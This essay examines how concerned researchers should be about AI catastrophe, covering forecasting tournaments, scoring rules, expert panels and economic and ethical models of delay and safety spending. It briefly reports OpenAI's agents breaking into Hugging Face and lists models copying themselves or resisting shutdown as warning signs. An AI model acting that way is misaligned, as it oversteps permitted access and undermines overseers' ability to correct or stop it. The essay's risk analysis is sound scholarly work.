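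He also admits that although a leading company has more influence over its rivals, staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Some of the researchers who broke with Anthropic think it has pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself, and some people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* considered support for the leading companies one of the safety movement's mistakes. The dispute depends on how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

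Fear can also make concentrated power look attractive. If a technology might kill everyone, it seems sensible to let only a few trusted organisations develop it. Those organisations would control the most powerful technology in the world, and outsiders could do little to check how they used it. Amodei rejects a halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. Someone who distrusts his company or his government could object to either of them building it first for the same reason. Many ESPAI respondents worry about authoritarian rulers using AI, but there is little evidence on whether worry about extinction makes researchers more willing to accept concentrated power.

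Warnings may also work as advertisements. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, its share price rose 15.9%. Investors may have thought the delay would prevent an expensive accident, or that it meant the next model would be extraordinarily powerful. Nolan reports that rumours of a breakthrough in using Anthropic's AI to defeat encryption had spread over the weekend. We can't tell from one day's trading how much each of these mattered, but it gives no sign that investors punish a company for announcing a delay.

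When worried employees resign, a company's staff may become less careful overall. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 researchers would object to a dangerous release. If ten of them leave, and only one of their ten replacements would object, the number of objectors falls from 20 to 11. A resignation can still do good if it draws attention to a problem, as Jacob Coxon's did, and some people who leave have little influence left to lose. Rosie Campbell told Reuters that it had been getting harder to shape the technology's direction before she left OpenAI in 2024. The evidence is only anecdotal, because nobody has published a comparison of the views of people who leave AI companies with those of their replacements.

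Finally, people may stop listening if predicted disasters keep failing to arrive. How much trust a forecaster should lose after a quiet period depends on the forecast. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a forecaster is right and a 50% chance that there is no danger. If the forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years and nothing happens, your trust should fall only to about 47%. If the forecast was a 70% chance within three years, your trust should fall to about 23%. People who give high probabilities and early dates therefore risk more of their credibility, though they may have to if they believe the danger is close.

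There is little direct evidence of alarm fatigue among AI researchers. Their median estimate in the ESPAI surveys didn't fall between 2016 and 2024, despite many warnings and no catastrophe. The public may respond differently. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. They found that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Reuters reported that the public had grown especially alarmed since then.

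## Can evidence settle how worried researchers should be?

Worry might lead people to build AI more safely and still be out of proportion to the danger. Under the simplest definition, a researcher's level of concern is ideal if the probability she assigns to catastrophe matches the evidence. If the evidence supports a 3% chance, she should believe the chance is 3%, however that belief affects her work.

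Somebody then has to know which number the evidence supports. With ordinary forecasts, people learn which forecasters to trust by comparing their predictions with what happened.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as she says they will. When she gives a 10% chance of rain, it should rain about one time in ten. But in a town where it rains one day in ten, she could say 10% every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Scoring rules also reward forecasters for telling wet days from dry ones.

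The best-known rule is the Brier score. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, use a version that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (as wrong as possible). To calculate the score, they subtract the probability the forecaster gave to what happened from 1, square the result and double it.

Suppose Ana gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and Ben gives 1%. If there is no catastrophe, Ana scores 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 and Ben scores 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002, so Ben does better. If there is one, Ana scores 2 × 0.9² = 1.62 and Ben scores 2 × 0.99² = 1.96, so Ana does better.

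The Brier score is a "proper" rule, which means forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they really believe. If the true chance is 10%, Ana would average a better score than Ben over many such centuries (0.180 against 0.196). But Ben would beat her in nine centuries out of ten, and we get only one. If humanity reaches 2100 safely, Ben's forecast will have given that outcome only 1.1 times the probability Ana's did (99% against 90%), which is hardly any evidence that his was better. If AI has caused human extinction, Ana's forecast will have been closer, but nobody will be alive to learn from the result.

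Karger and colleagues prefer a logarithmic score for existential risks because it separates small probabilities more sharply. Someone who calls an event impossible gets an infinitely bad score if it happens. Logarithmic scoring also requires a known outcome, so we can't use it today to decide between Ana and Ben.

Some scholars want a rule that punishes people more for underestimating an existential risk than for overestimating it, since missing a real one would be worse. Karger and his co-authors instead want forecasters to give honest probabilities and policymakers to weigh the consequences of error afterwards, because people will stop trusting forecasters who inflate their numbers for a good cause.

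### Accurate worry and useful worry

In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish whether an emotion is fitting from whether it is good to have. An emotion is fitting if its object is the way the emotion presents it. Fear presents something as dangerous, so fear of a dangerous thing is fitting, provided that it isn't far too strong or too weak for the danger. A fitting emotion can still be bad to have. For example, amusement at a joke can be fitting because the joke is funny, even when it would be cruel to laugh.

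A researcher who tests AI models for dangerous abilities may be right to be afraid and still do worse work because the fear makes her sleep badly, rush her experiments and see a threat in every ambiguous result. A colleague who wrongly thinks the danger is negligible may run better tests because he takes pride in careful work. The first researcher might do well to worry less, even though the danger would be just as great.

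People can make the same mistake in the other direction. If alarmed companies delay risky models, that may be a good reason to want them alarmed, but it isn't evidence that the chance of catastrophe is 20% rather than 2%.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but we can ask whether people who forecast well on other subjects are worried about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 80 experts on threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within two years.

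The tournament ran from June to October. Participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and revised both in teams, and the organisers paid prizes for persuasive explanations. For dates after 2030, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predict each other's forecasts and earn more for predicting them well. This gives quick feedback, but it measures how well participants know each other's opinions, so someone who alone knew the truth could score badly.

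Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts, with about 30 AI experts answering:

| AI-caused event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
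| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Although the experts' estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', both groups gave AI the largest share when they divided an imaginary extra $10,000 among the threats. So people can agree that a risk deserves more attention even when they differ on how likely it is.

Among both superforecasters and experts, those who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower risk estimates. This would support the sceptics if people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting the distant future, but nobody has shown that they are. The superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting superforecasters' answers, but no better at predicting experts' answers. Many of the superforecasters had been discussing forecasts with each other for years.

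Four months of argument changed few participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already thought. Participants had little reason to worry that a bad forecast made in 2022 would embarrass them in 2100. It also fits this explanation that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

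A more charitable explanation for the pattern in their forecasts is that someone who thinks the danger will come from systems that don't exist yet *should* be more extreme about 2100 than about 2024. The format probably didn't help. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants complained of slow written exchanges, and one reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

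### A smaller group argues for longer

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people, half sceptical and half concerned. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, written discussion and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said the discussion wasn't what had changed their estimates.

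Each side could summarise the other's arguments well by the end, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the gap. Both groups also expected powerful AI, giving about a 90% chance that by 2100 it would outdo people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected that in 2450.

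When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included very bad outcomes short of extinction, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. So the sceptics saw a similar total risk from AI, but spread it over a much longer time.

The two sides also started from different comparisons. Sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard. The concerned participants pointed to the many large animals that died out when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. Both comparisons have some merit, and no experiment can show which one AI resembles more.

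### Who has been right so far

The tournament also included short-range questions so the organisers could check participants' accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of its 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. Across three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the results that AI achieved an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

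This is a good reason to trust superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress, but not to trust experts more in general. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both expected too much of climate technology. Specialists forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to be a field where progress was fast.

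Participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about long-term risks.

The superforecasters may have been calm partly because they expected slow progress. After the tournament, Hadshar reports, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Faster progress should therefore make superforecasters noticeably more worried, but still much less worried than the experts.

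A second check comes from Epoch AI's analysis of forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, about three quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. If worried people simply exaggerated everything about AI, these forecasts should have been too high. The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The group also expected the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

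They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers from medium to high, which it did. However, they overestimated how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem. These results show no general habit of exaggerating AI progress among worried forecasters, but a good forecast of next year's revenue doesn't mean that someone can predict an AI takeover.

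### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, company staff and superforecasters. In May and June 2026, it asked again about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. It published medians for two scenarios of AI progress up to 2030: a slow one in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid one in which it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Insider.gr, drawing on a Bloomberg article, also reports the medians without any assumption about speed.

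| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, no assumption | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

In 2022 the tournament's AI experts gave the same event a 12% chance by 2100. The panel's lower estimate is more likely because different kinds of people answered than because experts became calmer while AI advanced faster than they had predicted. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, according to a reader who quotes the full report, and the panel draws on a broader range of professions.

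The superforecasters' figure barely changed, from 2.13% to 2.4%. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that between summer 2025 and spring 2026, they raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. They seem to think that AI will affect society more than they used to believe, but that it is not much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people.

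They think smaller disasters are likely. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median expert gave 62%. The disagreement is about whether such accidents could grow into something far worse before people react.

Progress can also be faster than the panel expects. In the spring survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3 hours 24 minutes, with an 80% success rate. METR had already measured a model at 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. All these risk estimates also predate the Hugging Face break-in.

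### Do such percentages mean anything?

Critics such as Hussein Abbass call these numbers unscientific. Their criticism is more credible because nobody can score the numbers for accuracy and because the public's answers changed enormously with the format of the question.

Narayanan and Kapoor based a policy argument on this complaint in 2024. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they call probability estimates of existential risk from AI "pseudo-quantification" because they make speculation look like measurement. Insurers can count past car accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but there are no past AI takeovers to count and no physical laws that predict how societies would respond to one. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk turned out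 to be negligible.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can see who repeatedly predicts AI progress correctly. This is true of short-range forecasts, but the argument is weaker for estimates of extinction, because accuracy over three years hasn't correlated with any particular view of the risk.

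Katja Grace has a better reply in the AI Impacts FAQ. Governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to rush or regulate a technology rests on a guess about its dangers. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. On those figures alone, the rule is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above 0.2%. A minister who rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower than that, even if she has never estimated it.

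A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, formerly AI Snake Oil, noticed a related problem in their essay. They write that restrictive policies are likely to *increase* existential risk, but if nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it is hard to see how they could be confident about this.

Grace is right that people who refuse to give a number are still guessing. Her argument doesn't show that the guesses are any good, and she thinks people should often respond to the survey's figures with more careful analysis. The sensible compromise is to use the percentages where precision isn't needed. They can reveal that two people disagree by a factor of eight when both would have said "unlikely", and they can expose contradictions, as in ESPAI's answers about loss of control. They can also show whether a decision depends on the exact figure. The minister's decision doesn't, if she accepts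 that the chance is between 1% and 20%. The percentages can't support a policy that makes sense at 5% but not at 4%, because nobody can detect that difference.

### When agreement is weak evidence

If many experts independently arrived at 10%, we would have more reason to believe it than if one did, because their errors would partly cancel out. Experts who get their opinions from the same source repeat its errors.

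An extreme example is *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026), which asked 241 language models from 33 developers ESPAI's general question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0 to 70% for the researchers who answered the same question in 2023. The models chose loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers.

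The models' close agreement is less impressive than the same agreement among 241 human experts would be, because the models had probably all learned from much the same text, including reports of the surveys, and developers train them in similar ways. They mentioned surveys or experts in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements.

If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 241 judges reduces error only as much as averaging two independent ones. Even at a correlation of 0.1, it reduces error only as much as averaging about ten independent judges. Kauk didn't measure this correlation, but a low one is implausible because the models share sources.

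One result is harder to explain as models repeating what people have written. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. They may understand the danger better, or may just have absorbed more of what worried people write. Newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones, which is weak evidence against the idea that better understanding explains the difference.

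People also learn from shared sources. The opinions of researchers who attend the same meetings and read the same arguments aren't independent evidence, and neither are those of superforecasters who have spent years discussing their views with each other. In the 2023 project, one of the best predictors of whether participants would change their minds was whether their peers did. If researchers start asking chatbots about the risk before they fill in surveys, and developers train new chatbots on the results, survey answers could converge without anyone learning more about AI.

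### What should change a reasonable person's mind

The more strongly evidence favors one possibility over another, the more it should change an estimate. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%. She thinks there is an 80% chance that researchers will catch models resisting shutdown in tests by 2030 if a catastrophe is coming, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her estimate should rise to about 17% if they catch this and fall to about 1.3% if they don't. It would be a mistake to raise her estimate in the first case but leave it unchanged in the second.

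The four kinds of observation below bear on what the two sides actually dispute.

| | Should raise the estimate | Should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Models copy themselves or resist shutdown although nobody prompted them to | Much more capable models don't do this for years, even when they can't tell that they are in a test |
| Control | Safety methods that work on one generation of models fail on the next | Researchers correctly predict how new models will behave in unfamiliar situations |
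| Speed | AI research accelerates while people direct less and less of it | Extra help from AI stops speeding research up |
| Response | Companies and governments carry on as before after serious incidents | They quickly fix or withdraw dangerous systems |

The row on behaviour comes closest to the evidence both sides asked for in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute found that sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The concerned participants would become less worried if METR or a similar group found no such abilities by 2030. AI's near-term economic effects and many of its new skills would change few minds, because both sides expect them.

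Some of this evidence has since arrived. The Hugging Face break-in should have raised most sceptics' estimates of the risk at least a little, though less for those who blame OpenAI, as Yann LeCun does. METR's finding that AI is speeding up work at Anthropic is also a reason to raise them.

On the other side, the panel gave even odds in spring 2026 that American, British or European authorities would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't meet the panel's definition of a restriction because the models had already been released, but it suggests that governments can act faster than many people assume.

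None of this is likely to bring the two sides together soon. The 2023 participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. The institute calculated that the answer to one of the best questions would, on average, narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the two sides by about 1.2 points.

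## How does the right level of concern depend on values?

Two researchers can both be right about the facts of AI risk and still disagree about whether to delay the most powerful systems, because their values differ. Suppose both put the chance of extinction at 5% and think a one-year delay would cut it to 4.5%. One may oppose the delay because people would die that year from diseases AI could have cured. The other may support it because future generations would never be born if humanity died out.

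### The break-even rule

Suppose a precaution costs C and lowers the probability of a loss L. The expected loss it avoids is the fall in probability multiplied by L, so the precaution is worth taking when that fall is greater than C divided by L. The earlier example of the minister and the safety rule used the same reasoning.

The rule depends on how much a precaution would reduce the risk, which isn't the same as how large the risk is. Someone who thinks extinction is 0.1% likely has good reason to pay for a cheap precaution that would halve that risk, but no one has reason to pay for a precaution that wouldn't work, even if they think extinction is 50% likely.

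Two illustrative cases show how much the answer depends on what a precaution costs. In the first, the world spends 1% of a year's output, about $1.1 trillion, on making AI safer. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, extinction would be an $80,000 trillion loss. The spending is worth it if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.0014 percentage points, or roughly 1 in 70,000.

American agencies use the $10 million figure to decide how much to spend on preventing a death. It reflects what Americans can afford, and many people dislike putting a lower price on lives in poorer countries. But even if we scaled it to the world's average income, which would lower it to about $1.6 million, the break-even point would rise only to about 0.009 points.

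In the second case, AI would have prevented all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur during a one-year delay. Counting lives alone, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points (60 million divided by 8 billion). This threshold is about 550 times the first, because $1.1 trillion is equivalent to only 110,000 lives at $10 million each.

The two researchers expect a delay to cut the risk by 0.5 points, so the delay fails this test. If AI could have prevented only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold would be 0.075 points and the delay would pass easily. The disagreement over how many deaths AI could prevent is about facts, but the other disagreements below are mostly about values.

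### Is faster growth worth a chance of extinction?

AI could also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk that would justify. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of extinction. He chose these numbers only to illustrate the trade-off.

By the usual American estimates, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. The first year of using AI therefore costs 6% of a year's consumption (1% of six years' worth) and gains 10%. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, so a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because another year of AI would then cost as much as it gained.

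How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, and people should use AI for 40 years. By then they consume 55 times as much and have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. If gamma is 2, each doubling improves life half as much as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and having taken a 4% chance of extinction.

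If the annual risk were 2%, the first year would bring a loss of 12% and a gain of only 10%, so in both cases they should never start. The right level of concern therefore depends heavily on the facts as well as on values.

Jones then considers a one-time risk of extinction when AI is launched, and allows for the possibility that AI halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting if the alternative is never using AI.

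| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If gamma is 2 or more, even infinite wealth adds little, because money can only make a year of life so good. This limit doesn't apply to extra years of life, which are the same thing that extinction would take away. A researcher who expects AI mainly to make people richer should therefore accept much less risk than one who expects it to slow ageing.

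Jones points out that even if the risk is no higher than the 29% cutoff, it may be better to delay launching AI for as long as safety work can still lower the risk.

### How much is safety worth?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks what people should pay to make it safer. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of people. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year.

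In his main example, the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%. Safety spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy would be to spend 15.8% of output, or about $13,000 per American, every year for the decade, which would cut the risk to 0.67%.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen ones. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. In his main example, the best level would fall to zero if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

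The weakest part of this calculation is its estimate of how much safety the money would buy. Nobody has tried to spend trillions of dollars on AI safety, and there are probably too few trained people to spend that much well. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. His results are better evidence for a large increase in spending than for any particular percentage.

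The two papers are compatible, although one can justify accepting a 29% risk and the other recommends huge spending to reduce a 1% risk. A patient who agrees to a dangerous operation will still pay for a better surgeon. Similarly, a researcher can want AI built and still think the world spends far too little on making it safe.

### How long to wait

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) also compares AI to surgery. Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book made AI risk famous, considers only the interests of people already alive in this paper. He thinks building superintelligence is unlike playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

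The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, and people of every age died only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Launching it now would give people longer lives on average than never launching it, as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97% (3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years). If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

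But people could also launch it later, when it is safer. In Bostrom's timing model, safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying of other causes. The table shows the best waiting time under four sets of values.

| What counts | 20% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | No wait |
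| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| The same, and life after superintelligence is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait |
| The same again, and extra years matter less in a longer life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

In the last column, people who agree about the risk and the speed of safety work could want to launch immediately or wait 29 years, depending on their values. If the risk is 5% and falls by 10% a year, all four sets of values favour launching immediately.

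The model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. To give people an average of 40 years left, Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, or 200 million people. The actual number is about 62 million, based on his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, because most people alive today are too young to be near death. If we put an annual death rate of 0.75% into his formula, the first wait in the table grows from eight months to about 11 years. The best wait would be somewhat shorter than 11 years, since the death rate would rise as today's population aged, but still far longer than eight months.

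Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters. Researchers could probably learn the most about safety by studying the finished system, so he suggests moving quickly until it exists, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military programmes, and says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

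### People who don't exist yet

Leaving out future people makes a large difference. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic objected that this choice more or less decides the answer in advance. The critic asked how politicians would react if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Politicians would surely call it a catastrophe, even though nobody alive would die any sooner.

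Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on today's citizens than on future ones, whom they often leave with large debts. Another commenter cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it plainly. More people did when the researchers told them to consider the long-term consequences, so answers to the plain question may not show what people value on reflection.

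A reply in the same discussion defends the focus on existing people as one caucus in a "moral parliament", where someone unsure which moral theory is right can give each theory some votes. On that approach, Bostrom's numbers are only one input to a decision.

If we count another 8 billion people who would otherwise live in the future, the threshold for a one-year delay falls from 0.75 to 0.375 points, and the two researchers' delay becomes worthwhile. With 80 billion future people it falls to about 0.07 points, and with a trillion to about 0.006. In Jones's spending model, giving future people as much weight as one more generation raises the best level of spending from 15.8% of output to 29.5%.

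For someone who gives a lot of weight to future people, the main drawback of waiting to deploy AGI is the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares this chance with the risk from AGI itself. If the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year, people should keep waiting as long as each year of safety work cuts AGI's risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who want to survive should accept even larger risks, since they lose less than humanity would if the gamble fails.

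Many economists give later benefits less weight, which is called discounting. At 3% a year, a person living a century from now counts about one nineteenth as much as a person today, and someone living in 300 years counts about one seven-thousandth. Discounting money makes sense because future people will probably be richer and need it less. Counting a life for less just because it comes later is harder to justify. Discounting doesn't always favour speed, though. In Bostrom's second row it lengthens the wait, because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries that superintelligence might give people.

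Caring more about the future doesn't always favour caution either. Jones recalculated the case of infinite consumption and a gamma of 2 with very little discounting. The acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI didn't lengthen lives, but rose from 30.4% to 91.2% if it did, since every later generation would live longer too. The 91.2% depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If the alternative is a delay, later generations still get their longer lives, and the case for taking so large a risk mostly disappears.

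Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that a democratic government can't base its policy on the interests of all possible future people, because that would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people alive now. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, as Jones also found. People who disagree about how much future generations matter can therefore agree that current spending is too low, even if they disagree about a long halt to AI development.

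### Aversion to the worst outcome

Under the break-even rule, a 1% chance that all 8 billion people die is as bad as the certain death of 80 million. Many people think the extinction risk is worse, because nobody would be left to recover or remember. Jones acknowledges that his models leave this out and that including it could lower the acceptable level of risk. If extinction is ten times as bad as the deaths it involves, the threshold for a one-year delay falls from 0.75 to 0.075 points.

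A more extreme approach ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Statisticians call this the minimax rule, and *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) describes it as "extreme conservatism or pessimism". If building AI could cause extinction and doing without it couldn't, the rule forbids building AI even when the chance of extinction is one in a trillion. But doing without AI could also end in extinction, for example through a pandemic that AI would have stopped. The rule then can't choose between the two options, because their worst outcomes are the same.

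The argument for caution is stronger when a mistake would be irreversible and waiting would teach us something. If people delay AI and later decide they were too cautious, they can resume development, although those who died during the delay are still lost. Nobody could correct a mistake that caused human extinction. This supports a temporary delay more than a permanent ban, which would also give up everything people might have gained from safe AI.

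### Who gains and who is harmed

The calculations so far add up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. Jones notes that poor people would reasonably accept more risk for faster growth, because extra consumption would improve their lives more. Bostrom makes a similar point about people who are old or ill. If AI added 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 20 years left could accept up to a 50% chance of dying in the attempt, but someone with 70 years left could accept only up to 22%.

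Some people think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone badly off. Bostrom argues that this view favours launching sooner, since the worst-off people have the least to lose and often can't wait. His argument assumes they would share in the benefits. If only rich people could afford the new medicine, poor people would face the same risk of extinction for little in return.

Concern for people who are badly off can also lead researchers to work on the harms AI is already causing. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion either to cut the risk of extinction by 0.0001 percentage points or to fix faulty medical software that would otherwise kill 5,000 patients. The first option is better by a simple count of expected lives, because it saves 8,000 on average and the second saves 5,000.

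Someone could agree with every probability given by a colleague who works on extinction and still choose to help the patients, because the patients are already being wronged or because the benefit to them is nearly certain. But anyone who makes that choice should say how large the difference in expected lives would have to be to change their mind. Few people would still choose the patients if the first option saved 8 million lives on average.

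### When is the evidence strong enough?

Values can also affect what researchers report. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends, Rudner wrote, "on how serious a mistake would be". We should demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

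Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. One of Rudner's examples was the first atomic bomb. He wanted to know how sure the scientists had needed to be that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves that question.

Researchers who test AI models face the same problem. Suppose one of them thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. If wrongly calling the model safe would be 100 times as bad as wrongly calling it dangerous, she should call it dangerous whenever the chance is above about 1%. If the first mistake would be only five times as bad, the threshold is about 17%, and she should call the model safe. Two testers with the same evidence and probability estimate could therefore publish opposite conclusions.

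Richard Jeffrey, an American philosopher, replied that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. His main reason was that the same hypothesis can matter to many decisions. A given probability that a polio vaccine contains no live virus might be high enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not children, and a scientist can't tell from the hypothesis who will get the vaccine. Similarly, a 10% chance that a model is dangerous might be acceptable if a few supervised researchers use it, but far too high if anyone can download it.

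Rudner had already considered this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and so has still had to decide that the evidence is good enough. One can object that having a degree of belief isn't the same as accepting a claim about it. But a tester still has to decide when to stop testing and publish, and that decision depends partly on how bad a mistake would be.

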